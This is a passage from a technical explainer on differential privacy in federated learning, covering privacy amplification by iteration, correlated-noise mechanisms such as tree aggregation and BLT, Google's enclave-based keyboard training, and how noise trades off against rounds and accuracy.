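Take a model with a single parameter w. In each round, the other patients' gradients move w a tenth of the way towards some fixed value. Anna's clipped gradient has full length and always points the same way, so it pushes w by a further distance s = ηC. The noise then moves w at random, with standard deviation σs:

wₜ₊₁ = 0.9·wₜ + b + s + σs·Z

Without Anna, the s is missing. After one round, the average values of w with and without her differ by s. In the next round this gap shrinks to 0.9s and she adds another s, which makes 1.9s. The gap keeps growing but never passes 10s, because at that point it shrinks by as much as she adds. The noise from earlier rounds shrinks too, and its total standard deviation settles at about 2.3σs. An attacker who sees only the last w has to tell apart two normal distributions whose centres are μ standard deviations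 apart. If the factor is c instead of 0.9,

μ = (1/σ) · √( (1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T) )

When every model is visible, μ is √T/σ. At c = 0.9 the first fraction is 19, so the privacy loss from releasing only the last model never exceeds the loss from 19 visible releases. The table gives ε for σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Rounds | Every model visible | Only the last visible, c = 0.9 | Only the last visible, c = 0.999 |
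|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 1.7 | 28 |

The last column also has a ceiling, but at 1,999 releases it is too high to be much use.

If c = 1, neither the gap nor the noise from earlier rounds shrinks. After T rounds the gap is Ts and the noise is √T·σs, so μ is √T/σ again, and hiding 9,999 of the 10,000 models doesn't improve Anna's privacy. Hiding them does help if she takes part only in the first round, because the gap then stays at s while the noise keeps growing.

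### What the theorems assume

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved a general version of that last case. They call an update contractive if it never moves two models further apart. Suppose two training runs start a distance d apart and then go through the same T contractive updates, each followed by fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. If only the final models are visible, the Rényi privacy loss is at most

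R(α) ≤ α·d² / (2Tτ²)

The proof uses each round's noise to hide an equal share of the gap, d/T. Each round adds α(d/T)²/(2τ²) to the privacy loss, and these T terms sum to the formula. The proof needs contraction so that the rest of the gap doesn't grow before later rounds' noise hides it.

In a single pass through n records, one at a time, the last person therefore has the full privacy loss of one noisy step, while the first has only 1/n of it. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM* (2023) states the rule informally, saying that a step with privacy loss ε if revealed at once has a loss of about ε/k if only the model k steps later is revealed. (Here ε is the Rényi measure; the ordinary ε falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√k.) Unlike amplification by sampling, this doesn't require the order of the records to be random or secret. A hospital could also finish with noisy steps on public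 records, so that later noise protects even its last patient.

Gradient steps are contractive if the loss is convex and smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate) and the learning rate is small enough. But this didn't yet cap the privacy loss of training that goes through the same data many times. Feldman and colleagues note that their bound is tight when every update leaves the model unchanged (c = 1), in which case the privacy loss from repeated participation matches the composition bound.

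Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, obtained a ceiling by assuming strong convexity: the loss must curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This corresponds to c below 1. For a curvature of at least 1 and training on the full dataset at every step, the Rényi loss after T steps is proportional to

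1 − e^(−ηT/2)

The privacy loss grows in proportion to T early in training, as it does under composition, and then flattens out. Logistic regression with a squared penalty on large weights meets the assumption, so the result covers some models that hospitals use.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, managed without strong convexity by confining the parameters to a convex region of diameter D. After each step, the algorithm moves any model that has left the region back to its nearest point. Two runs can then never be more than D apart, whatever happened earlier. The proof forgets everything before the last stretch of training, treats the models at that point as D apart, and lets the remaining noise cover the gap. For n records, sampling rate q and learning rate η, the result up to a constant factor is

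R(α) ≲ α · (q²/σ²) · min( T, Dn/(ηC) )

The second quantity in the brackets is roughly the number of rounds one person's record would need to push the model across the region. A matching lower bound, which uses linear loss functions, shows that the privacy loss can keep growing until about that round.

This burn-in period can be very long, although Altschuler and Talwar call it "small". With 10,000 patients and a region small enough for 100 full-length steps to cross, the threshold is a million rounds, or 10,000 passes through the data at 1% sampling. Few projects would train long enough to benefit. With strong convexity, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of patients, and the parameters don't have to stay in a bounded region. The threshold is then roughly 1/(learning rate × minimum curvature), apart from logarithmic factors.

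### The federated versions

Three analyses apply the idea to federated learning. *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning through Local Training* (Bastianello, Liu and Johansson, 2024) covers clients that add noise in every local step. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies federated averaging in which clients add noise before uploading. *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning* (Chen, Liang and Tu, 2026) uses the natural noise of a radio channel.

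| Analysis | Loss function | Parameters | What the attacker sees | Comparison with composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastianello and colleagues | Smooth, strongly convex | Unbounded | The final model | No measured gap |
| Sun and colleagues | Smooth, may be non-convex | Unbounded | The global model after the last round | Growth rates only |
| Chen and colleagues | Smooth, may be non-convex | Bounded region | The final model, from outside the system | Calculated ε below a composition baseline |

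The first result has the same form as Chourasia's, with T replaced by the number of rounds times the number of local steps. In a test with 100 clients and a five-parameter logistic regression, the remaining error rose from 0.03 to 85 as the noise variance rose from one millionth to 10. The results don't include the ε for each noise level, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy is lost for a given privacy guarantee.

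The second would be the most important, because it claims a limit on privacy loss for neural networks without confining their parameters. With a constant learning rate, the claim is false. The stated guarantee becomes stronger as the smoothness constant L increases. But L is only an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change, so any loss function that satisfies the assumption for one L also satisfies it for every larger L, and choosing a larger L can't make the same training more private.

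Linear losses give a counterexample. Suppose replacing one record reverses the slope of one client's loss. The models trained on the two datasets then move apart by the same distance in every round, while the accumulated noise grows only like √T, so μ grows like √T without limit. Bending the loss slightly far from the model's path would make it formally non-convex and change almost nothing. The proof goes wrong in the instalments, because the stated formula requires the first round's noise to cover more of the gap than exists at that point. This breaks the paper's rule that the interpolation weights lie between 0 and 1. Under that rule, the best choice of weights gives the same result as ordinary composition. The bound for Noisy-FedProx, the variant that penalises moving away from the global model, fails on the same example.

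Sun and colleagues also analyse learning rates that shrink over time. In that case the privacy loss does stay below a fixed ceiling, even if the attacker sees every model. If round t moves the model at most 1/t as far as the first round did, and the noise stays the same size, the round adds only 1/t² as much to ρ. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 2, so plain composition keeps the total ρ below twice the first round's. By round 1,000, however, the noise is 1,000 times as large relative to the update as it was at the start. Over T rounds, the distance training can move the model grows only like the logarithm of T, while the accumulated noise can grow like √T.

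Their experiments include a membership attack on ten target clients by an attacker who intercepts the parameters in transit. Without noise, the attack identified all ten by round 600. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it identified between two and four, with no clear trend after round 400. With 0.01, the number identified rose from four at round 200 to seven at round 1,000. Because this attacker sees messages during training, any levelling off in the results is not evidence about the effect of hiding intermediate models.

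The wireless result is sound in principle, even for non-convex losses, if the parameters stay in a bounded region. Just before the last round, the models with and without the changed record are at most D apart, where D is the region's diameter. The last update can stretch that gap by a factor of at most 1 + ηL and add the record's own effect, and the last round's noise has to mask the total. The privacy loss is therefore capped at that of one release in which a single record could move the model across the whole region.

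That ceiling is low only if the region is small compared with the noise of one round. Chen and colleagues calculated ε for a region of diameter 0.5, which is tiny for a region that has to contain all the weights of a neural network. With their other settings and constant signal scaling, the ε given by the formula (correcting an apparent misprint of n for η) levels off after about 220 rounds for 10 clients and about 19,000 rounds for 100 clients. Gaussian noise can also move the parameters any distance, and the published update rule has no step that brings them back into the region, though one would be easy to add.

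### Who sees only the final model?

In federated learning, the server normally sends intermediate models to clients every round, so they don't stay hidden. Feldman and colleagues noted in 2018 that their analysis assumes secret intermediate computations, which rules out sharing intermediate updates, "a standard step in federated learning". The later federated algorithms do share them. In Bastianello's system, every active client sends its result to the coordinator, which sends an average back to all of them. Chen's server broadcasts the global model each round.

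The ceiling therefore applies to people who use only the finished model. It doesn't apply to the server, for which the full composed total must be counted, or to clients, who receive the model in the rounds they join. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (Liang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) states the same restriction for another wireless system. Its guarantee hides everything one user contributed from a curious outsider who sees the final model, but it wouldn't directly apply to a curious base station, which knows which devices take part.

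Privacy loss keeps growing if another client sees even an occasional intermediate model. In the one-parameter example with c = 0.9, suppose the client sees every 50th model. Each one gives it the exact starting point for the next 50 rounds, so the privacy loss from those rounds adds to the earlier loss. Each 50-round stretch reveals about as much as 18.8 visible releases. Over 10,000 rounds, the 200 stretches reveal about as much as 3,760 releases, and ε is about 44 instead of the 1.7 when all intermediate models stay hidden.

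If a client takes 20 noisy local steps and uploads only the result, the server never receives the intermediate models. When the training loss is strongly convex, hiding these models can limit the privacy loss of each round however many local steps the client takes, but the privacy loss still adds up across rounds. Training entirely inside an enclave could also keep the intermediate models hidden, as long as the enclave doesn't send them to clients' devices.

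### Neural networks

The contraction argument does not hold for neural networks, because training can move two nearly identical models toward different minima of the loss. The small difference made by Anna's data can then grow instead of fading. Altschuler and Talwar wrote that convexity appears essential to a ceiling on privacy loss like theirs, and that a result without it would need new techniques, "if even true".

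Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, showed that hiding the intermediate models doesn't always stop the privacy loss from growing when the loss function is non-convex. He built a loss function that makes the last model store the evidence from all the earlier ones. The model is a single number. Its value rounded to the nearest ten holds a running total, and the remainder is the latest noisy output. Each gradient step measures how strongly the remainder suggests that the target record took part, adds the result to the running total, and cancels the remainder. Clipping would block such a large change if it came from one record, so the construction spreads it over ten billion dummy records. An attacker who reads the final total has nearly the same evidence as one who saw every model.

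Annamalai trained this model 5,000 times with the target record and 5,000 times without it, at theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The ε estimated from the final model alone matched the theoretical value each time, both for 100 rounds at 10% sampling and for 1,024 rounds at 1%. This doesn't contradict the ceiling for bounded regions, because a small region wouldn't have enough room for the running total.

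Nobody would train a useful model with that loss. The counterexample shows that no guarantee can cover every non-convex loss, but ordinary networks may have some property that makes hiding intermediate models worthwhile. Annamalai leaves that question open. In the earlier comparison, attackers did much better with all the noisy gradients than with the final model, which suggests that hiding helps against known attacks but doesn't justify claiming a smaller ε.

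According to Annamalai, audits of ordinary networks trained with random sampling generally found less leakage from the final model than the theory allows, while two audits without sampling came close to the theoretical limit. Hiding the intermediate models can help more with sampling because an attacker who sees every model can look for Anna in each round separately, while the final model blends the rounds together. For linear losses, the gain can be calculated. At σ = 1, with 1% sampling and 10,000 rounds, Anna's roughly 100 contributions add up to a shift of about 100C under noise of standard deviation 100C. That gives an ε of about 4.5, compared with 6.2 when every noisy sum is visible. For ten hospitals that use all their patients in every round, without sampling, the audits suggest that hiding the intermediate models may give the most exposed patients very little extra protection.

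## How do correlated noise and participation limits make many rounds cheaper?

When every intermediate model is visible, the privacy loss keeps growing, but a project can still get more accuracy for the same loss. The methods so far draw new, independent noise in each round and leave it there. However, gradient descent never uses one round's gradient on its own. If oₜ is the noisy sum from round t and the learning rate η is fixed, the model after T rounds is

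w_{T+1} = w₁ − η(o₁ + o₂ + … + o_T)

up to a constant that turns sums into averages. The model therefore depends on the running sum, and noise from round 1 stays in every later model unless a later round removes it. Correlated noise removes part of it: each round adds some new noise and subtracts some of the old.

### Four rounds by hand

Suppose Anna's phone takes part in one of four rounds, and the attacker may know which. Each scheme below must limit her privacy loss to that of one ordinary release, ρ = 1/(2σ²). With independent noise, the final sum contains four noise draws, each with standard deviation σC, so its error is √4·σC = 2σC.

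Now let gₜ be the sum of the clipped updates in round t, and let the server add noise to seven partial sums, arranged as a tree:

g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄
g₁ + g₂, g₃ + g₄
g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄

Anna's update enters three of these sums, whichever round she joins. Together her three contributions have length √3·C, so each sum needs noise of √3·σC to give her the same protection. But the server can read the final total from a single sum, with an error of only 1.73σC. The two pair sums also add up to this total, as do the four single gradients, and the best weighted average of all three estimates reduces the error to 1.31σC.

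A simpler scheme subtracts a fraction λ of the previous round's noise:

oₜ = gₜ + zₜ − λzₜ₋₁

The running sum then contains the latest draw in full but only 1 − λ of each earlier one. But o₂ now reveals something about z₁, the noise that hides g₁. An attacker can add λ times the first message to the second to get g₂ + λg₁ + z₂. If Anna took part in round 1, her update therefore appears four times, at strengths 1, λ, λ² and λ³, each time behind an independent draw of noise. At λ = 0.6, the squares of these strengths sum to 1.54, so each draw has to be √1.54 = 1.24 times as large as before.

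The table gives the error in each running sum, in units of σC.

| After round | Independent noise | Tree, fewest sums | Tree, all sums | Subtracting 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 2.24 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.31 | 1.51 |

Over four rounds, correlated noise helps only modestly, and the tree gives a larger error than independent noise in rounds 1 and 3. Over 1,024 rounds, the error from independent noise grows to 32σC. The simple tree has 11 levels, which gives an error of 3.3σC in the final sum and 10.5σC in the worst running sum. Subtracting 31/32 of the previous noise keeps the error below 5.8σC in every running sum.

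In *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show that this subtraction rule with λ = 1 − 1/√T makes the variance of the worst sum grow like √T instead of T. Better schemes reduce the growth to a power of log T. The paper also proves that Gaussian noise gives the same guarantee when each gradient depends on earlier outputs, as it does in training.

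Correlated noise makes individual gradients less accurate but their running sums more accurate. In a 40-step example at equal privacy, Pillutla and colleagues found that the average error in the running sums was 2.34 with correlated noise and 6.02 with independent noise. For single gradients, the errors were 1.70 and 1.10, respectively. The model moves less smoothly from one round to the next but stays closer to the path it would have taken without noise.

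### From a tree to four buffers

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, used the tree to train neural networks. They called the method DP-FTRL, after "follow the regularised leader", a family of algorithms that choose each model using the sum of all gradients so far. They designed it for settings such as training on phones, where the server can't choose participants at random, and its privacy guarantee holds for any order of the data. By round t, the server stores at most log₂(t) + 2 vectors the size of the model.

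Matrix factorisation generalises the tree. Write the gradients as rows of a table G, and let A be the matrix with ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above it, so that AG lists the running sums. The third row of A, for example, adds up the first three gradients and leaves out the rest. The server splits A into a product BM, adds independent noise Z to MG, and multiplies the result by B:

B(MG + Z) = AG + BZ

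The columns of M determine how strongly one person's update shows through the noise, and the rows of B determine how much noise reaches each running sum. Ordinary DP-SGD uses the identity matrix for M. In the scheme that subtracts a fraction λ, the entries in each column of M are 1, λ, λ² and so on. A computer can search for the M with the smallest error at a given privacy loss. Even without such a search, if B and M are both the square root of A, the error never exceeds about 3.3σC over 1,024 rounds. The simple tree's error is that low only after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when a single partial sum covers every round so far.

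With a general matrix, however, the noise for one round can depend on the noise from all the others, so the server needs memory for T vectors the size of the model. *(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) sets every entry of M to zero except on the main diagonal and a fixed number of diagonals just below it. The memory needed then depends on the number of these diagonals, called bands, instead of the number of rounds. In Google's production training of a Spanish keyboard model, switching from the tree to a banded matrix cut ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 over 2,000 rounds, with slightly better accuracy.

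A banded matrix for phones still needs hundreds of bands. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, replaced them with a few buffers that hold fading totals of past noise. They adapted an existing design, the buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism, to devices that take part more than once. "Toeplitz" means that an entry of the matrix depends only on how many rounds apart two rounds are. In round t the server draws new noise zₜ and computes

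ẑₜ = zₜ − Σⱼ ωⱼSⱼ, and then Sⱼ ← θⱼSⱼ + ẑₜ

The server adds ẑₜ to the round's sum. Each buffer Sⱼ decays at its own rate θⱼ, and ωⱼ sets how much of it the server subtracts. With a single buffer and ω = θ = λ, the buffer holds exactly the last draw, and the rule becomes the simple subtraction above. Several buffers with different rates can cancel both recent noise and noise from hundreds of rounds ago.

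The table compares the memory needed for the noise over 2,000 rounds with a keyboard model of 6.4 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one copy of the model takes about 26 megabytes.

| Method | Main improvement | Model-sized vectors stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (DP-FTRL) | Cancels noise without random sampling | about 11 | 0.3 GB |
| General matrix | Fits the noise to the planned training run | 2,000 | 51 GB |
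| Banded matrix, 400 bands | Low error with repeat participants | 400 | 10 GB |
| BLT | Nearly the same error, any number of rounds | 4 | 0.1 GB |

Saving memory reduces accuracy only slightly. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model on Stack Overflow posts for 2,052 rounds, with each user taking part up to six times. At ε = 2, the banded matrix reached 23.21% accuracy, a BLT with three buffers 23.13%, and an improved tree 22.54%. The banded matrix had an advantage because the number of rounds and the gaps between turns were known exactly. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) compares newer designs over 2,048 rounds with eight participations each, and a banded matrix still has the lowest error when there is no amplification by sampling.

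People running real projects rarely know the schedule in advance. Banded matrices lose accuracy quickly if devices return sooner than planned, and it's unclear how to continue them past the planned last round, whereas a BLT can keep running. For Google's Indonesian keyboard model, replacing the tree with a BLT lowered ρ from 0.94 to 0.20 with about the same accuracy.

### Why turns and gaps matter

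With independent noise, Anna's privacy loss depends only on how many times she takes part. With correlated noise, it also depends on how far apart her turns are, as the four-round tree shows. If she takes part in rounds 1 and 2, she contributes C to each of two single gradients, 2C to their pair and 2C to the total. In units of C, the squares add up to

1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10

If she takes part in rounds 1 and 3, her turns overlap only in the total, and the squares add up to 8. If her two turns fall in separate trees, the squares add up to 6, or 3 for each turn. For two adjacent turns they add up to 10, so those turns cause as much privacy loss as 3.3 turns in separate trees.

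The conference version of Kairouz and colleagues' paper underestimated the privacy loss when one tree covered several passes through the data, because its analysis did not account for a user contributing to the same partial sum more than once. They later published a correction. Starting a new tree for each pass avoids these repeated contributions, but the errors of the separate trees add up.

Banded matrices offer a cleaner solution. If M has at most b bands and Anna's turns are at least b rounds apart, then each turn affects a separate set of noisy outputs. Choquette-Choo and colleagues prove that her total loss after k turns is at most

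ρ = kκ²/(2σ²)

where κ is the length of the longest column of M, and σ now describes the new noise drawn in each round. The number of rounds, T, does not appear. It matters indirectly, because a longer run with the same phones gives each phone more turns. With independent noise, κ is 1 and the formula gives the familiar loss of k releases.

In a BLT, the effect of Anna's earlier turns shrinks over time but never reaches zero, so wider gaps between her turns always help privacy. As long as the entries of M don't increase away from the diagonal, the worst case is that she takes k turns as early as possible, exactly b rounds apart. The accountant therefore needs to evaluate only that pattern, not every possible schedule.

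Phones can enforce a minimum gap themselves. Each phone records when it last took part and waits, for example, three days before taking part again. The server doesn't have to select phones at random. But the timer measures the gap in hours, while the privacy formula needs it in rounds, so engineers learn the true minimum gap only after training. For the Spanish model, the smallest gap they could guarantee was 385 rounds, less than the 400 bands in its matrix, so they had to use a more general bound.

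These methods barely help ten hospitals that use every patient in every round. In the four-round tree, the squared contributions of a patient who takes part each time are 4 from the single gradients, 8 from the pairs and 16 from the total, which add up to 28, compared with 4 under independent noise. Keeping the same guarantee requires noise of √7·σC on each partial sum, which raises the error in the final sum from 2σC to 2.6σC. Even the best weighted average of the partial sums only brings it back to 2σC. Choquette-Choo and colleagues likewise found that the best matrix for full participation is close to the identity, which means independent noise. The hospitals would benefit only if different patients took turns. If they could also keep the selection secret, they could combine a banded matrix with amplification by sampling. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026)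 studies this combination for participants with a minimum gap between the rounds they join.

### Google's keyboard system

The system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026 gives Google much more control over turns and gaps. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, whereas in the older system it had to compute and upload a new update every time it took part. All training then runs in enclaves, the protected hardware that can prove which program it is running.

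A separate group of enclaves manages the keys. Before uploading data, the phone checks that a public log lists the key-management software and the policy for that data. The policy includes the complete Python training program, and the key service gives decryption keys only to enclaves running that program on approved software. A main enclave runs the program, checks the software on other enclaves, and passes parts of the work to them. Outsiders can read the program and see where it adds noise. The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, so if collecting the data takes six days, training has to finish in the remaining 24.

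Once the data is in one place, the program can spread participation as evenly as possible. Daly and colleagues trained an English model with 6,500 devices per round and 11.8 million uploads. Using every upload once takes about 1,820 rounds, so no device needs to take part more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the older system, a phone could return after six days. At about 100 rounds a day, a phone that returned whenever it could might take part eight times.

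| At 5,000 rounds | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most turns for one device | 8 | 3 |
| Smallest gap between turns | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| σ needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Few phones may have taken part eight times, but the guarantee has to cover any that did, and the noise this requires affects the whole model. The required noise variance fell by a factor of 3.4. Reducing the maximum from eight turns to three accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the rest comes from wider gaps between turns and a BLT matrix calculated for the new schedule. The new matrix also cancels noise better at any given σ, so comparing only the two σ values understates the improvement.

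The σ of 5.16 isn't directly comparable with the noise multipliers for independent noise. Three releases with independent noise at that σ would have a ρ of only 0.056, but the actual value is about four times as high because later rounds reveal part of the noise that protected earlier ones. Cancellation is still worthwhile because the reduction in the model's error more than makes up for the extra privacy loss.

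The new system also reaches more devices. In 3,000 rounds over 38 days, the older system trained a Japanese model on 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload takes a phone much less work than computing an update, so interruptions rarely stopped it. Most of the remaining phones had no suitable data.

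Google then tested an English model in live use, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a ρ of 0.215, while the existing production model had a ρ of 0.641 when recalculated for the same noise method. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to an ε of about 4.1 and 7.5. The best possible guess about whether someone took part would be right about 63% of the time for the new model and 71% for the old. The new model did about as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed the words it produced, and its training took three weeks instead of two months.

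### Why a published round can't run again

A training program may crash after weeks of work, so it regularly saves its state in encrypted form. If it published the model from round 200 and then restarted from round 190, it would publish a second version of round 200 with new noise. The accountant's total would not include this extra release. A dishonest server could get the same kind of extra release by restarting an enclave from an old copy.

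The key service prevents this by recording which saved state belongs to the latest published result. The program can't publish anything without updating that record in the same step. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its state every round and publishes a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. It can safely repeat rounds 201 to 205 because nobody outside the enclaves saw the original results.

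### What the system still can't do

So far, Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters. Much larger models may need enclaves with graphics processors and faster communication between machines. The live test shows that a small keyboard model can gain privacy without getting worse, but it provides little evidence about large language models. Google also tried only one configuration for each model.

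Whoever runs the training can't read the uploads but can see which ones each round uses, so random sampling doesn't strengthen the privacy guarantee. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads in a way outsiders can verify, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and keep secret which ones it uses.

The raw training data now leaves the phone in encrypted form, whereas in the original version of federated learning it stayed there. Google's researchers proposed a broader definition of federated learning in 2024, based on whether clients control which programs may use their data and how those programs anonymise it. The new system fits that definition, but a security failure could do more damage. Someone who broke into the old server might get updates from which they would have to reconstruct the text, while a flaw in the enclaves could expose the text itself. Key expiry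 shortens the period of risk, but the system enforces it only on a best-effort basis. The differential privacy guarantee covers what the program publishes, not data that escapes through faulty hardware.

Adding rounds also requires little extra noise only up to a point. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 devices per round, three turns each are enough for about 5,450 rounds. The next round would give some devices a fourth turn, which the guarantee would have to cover. Daly and colleagues show that the noise needed for a fixed ρ jumps whenever the maximum number of turns per device rises, and they recommend stopping just before a jump.

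## How much accuracy does the noise cost, and how many rounds are worth running?

Ten hospitals that use every patient's data in every round can't have each person take part only occasionally, as Google's keyboard system does. For a fixed privacy guarantee, each additional round they plan requires more noise in every round.

Suppose the hospitals fix the total ρ in advance. T releases cost ρ = T/(2σ²), so the noise multiplier has to be

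σ = √(T/(2ρ))

For a model with d parameters, the noise in the summed gradient has length about σC√d. Dividing by the number of patients, n, gives the noise in the average gradient:

noise length ≈ C√(dT/(2ρ)) / n

The average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C. The table shows the noise for a model with 10,000 parameters at ρ = 0.5, which gives an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Rounds T | σ | Noise with 1,000 patients | Noise with 100,000 patients |
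|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1C | 0.001C |
| 100 | 10 | C | 0.01C |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10C | 0.1C |

The number of patients, n, matters most, because the noise is inversely proportional to n but changes only with the square roots of T, d and ρ. With twice as many patients, the hospitals could run four times as many rounds at the same noise level.

Training can still make progress when the noise is longer than the gradient. If the gradient pointed the same way in every round, T rounds would move the model T times as far as one round, while the independent noise would accumulate to only √T times its length in one round. With 1,000 patients, the accumulated noise would be a tenth of the movement after either 100 or 10,000 rounds. But real gradients shrink as the model approaches its best setting, while the noise stays the same size.

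### The best number of rounds

A simple strongly convex loss shows what happens then. Let the loss be ½‖w − w*‖², a round bowl with the best model w* at the bottom. Training starts at distance 1 from w*, with C = 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance and adds new noise. After T rounds, the expected squared distance from w* is

(1 − η)^(2T) + η²s² · (1 − (1 − η)^(2T)) / (1 − (1 − η)²)

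where s = √(dT/(2ρ))/n is the noise length in one round. The error left over from the starting point, (1 − η)^(2T), shrinks exponentially. The error from the noise grows almost in proportion to T, because s² does.

| Rounds T | Squared error, 1,000 patients | Squared error, 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 28 | 0.017 | 0.0027 |
| 72 | 0.038 | 0.000004 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.00005 |

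The best number of rounds rises only from 28 with 1,000 patients to 72 with 100,000, but the lowest achievable error falls by a factor of about 4,300.

These turning points depend on the learning rate. At η = 0.01, the best number of rounds for 1,000 patients is about 300, and the best error is still 0.017. The privacy budget therefore limits how far training can usefully move the model, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of rounds. A project that has planned too many rounds can lower the learning rate instead of cutting rounds, but the extra rounds add communication without improving accuracy.

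Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, prove a similar trade-off for FedSGD when m clients hold N records between them and each client adds its own noise. Their loss is also strongly convex, and they keep the learning rate within a fixed range. A number of rounds proportional to log(dN) is enough to make the starting error negligible. If the clients hold similar amounts of data and d is larger than log N, the mean squared error of the parameters is then at most a constant times

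d/N + m·d²·log(dN) / (μ²N²)

Here μ is the privacy loss to the server over the whole run. The d/N term is sampling error, which remains even without privacy, and the rest is error added by the noise. If a thousand clinics hold the records instead of ten hospitals, the added error is a hundred times as large, because many more separate draws of noise enter the total.

In their simulations of logistic regression, more rounds also reduced the error at first and then increased it. At μ = 2, the error initially followed the non-private curve and then climbed sharply, especially beyond 100 iterations. At μ = 6, it stayed much closer to the non-private curve. Both privacy guarantees are weak, since at δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 2 corresponds to an ε of about 10 and μ = 6 to about 43. With a stricter guarantee, the error would start rising after fewer rounds.

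### A lower bound on the error

A cleverer algorithm can't remove this cost entirely. For μ below 1, Auddy and colleagues prove that for some data distributions every private federated method in a certain class has a mean squared error of at least

d / Σᵢ min( c₁nᵢ, c₂nᵢ²μ² ln(1/μ)/d )

where client i holds nᵢ records, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Without privacy, the sum would be proportional to the total number of records. With it, a client counts for whichever is smaller, its actual number of records or a number that depends on nᵢ². The proof shows that private messages can carry only a limited amount of information about the parameters, and then uses a standard inequality that ties the error of any estimate to the information available.

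The upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithmic factors, so Auddy and colleagues call their methods near-optimal. But the lower bound covers only methods in which each client uses a fresh batch of records in every round, while the methods they analyse use the same records every time. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a somewhat better method that reuses data.

For neural networks, the known guarantees are weaker, since training may stop at a point that is merely flat. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, give the usual form, in which the privacy part of the bound on the remaining gradient shrinks like

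(√d/(nε))^(1/2)

Halving it takes four times as many people. It also comes with an additional error from clipping that doesn't shrink with n.

### Larger cohorts

When only some clients take part in each round, the size of this cohort, B, affects two kinds of randomness. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) gives the variance of one parameter's averaged gradient, when clipping is inactive, as

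s²/B + C²σ²/B²

where s² is the variance between individual gradients. Doubling the cohort halves the sampling variance but quarters the privacy variance, provided σ stays the same. Private training therefore favours much larger cohorts than ordinary training. When Gaponov and colleagues trained image classifiers and a 30-million-parameter language model, privacy raised the best batch size by a factor of 10 to 100.

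But σ has to rise as the cohort grows, because each person takes part more often. For example, training might involve 100,000 people and 1,000 rounds, with a target of μ = 1 and random cohorts that the attacker can't see. By the central-limit approximation, a cohort of 1,000 then needs σ = 0.65, which puts noise of 0.00065C on each parameter of the average. A cohort of 10,000 needs σ = 3.2 and halves the noise to 0.00032C. Including all 100,000 people in every round lowers the noise by only about another 2% and takes ten times the computation.

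Up to this limit, larger cohorts improve accuracy for the same privacy guarantee but require more computation. Beyond it, only recruiting more people improves accuracy without weakening the guarantee. This calculation doesn't apply to a server that knows who takes part.

### More work between rounds

Local steps look like a way around the problem, since a client can take 60 steps and release only one noisy update. However, an update made of many steps can be longer than one made of a single step, and the noise has to match the longest update allowed. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, worked this out for clients that add noise after E local steps in each of R rounds. If each gradient has a limited length, the Gaussian noise in one round needs a variance proportional to E²R. Summed over R rounds, that makes

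E²R · R = (ER)²

which depends only on the total number of steps. Dividing 1,000 steps into 10 rounds or 100 leaves the accumulated noise the same. With Laplace noise and basic composition, the sum is (ER)² · R, so fewer rounds do reduce it. That fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the error can settle at a constant under Gaussian noise but diverges under Laplace noise.

Local steps can still improve the trade-off if they partly cancel each other out. An update of 60 steps may then be much shorter than the combined length of 60 separate gradients, so the client can clip it to a smaller C. But each client's model may drift towards what suits its own data.

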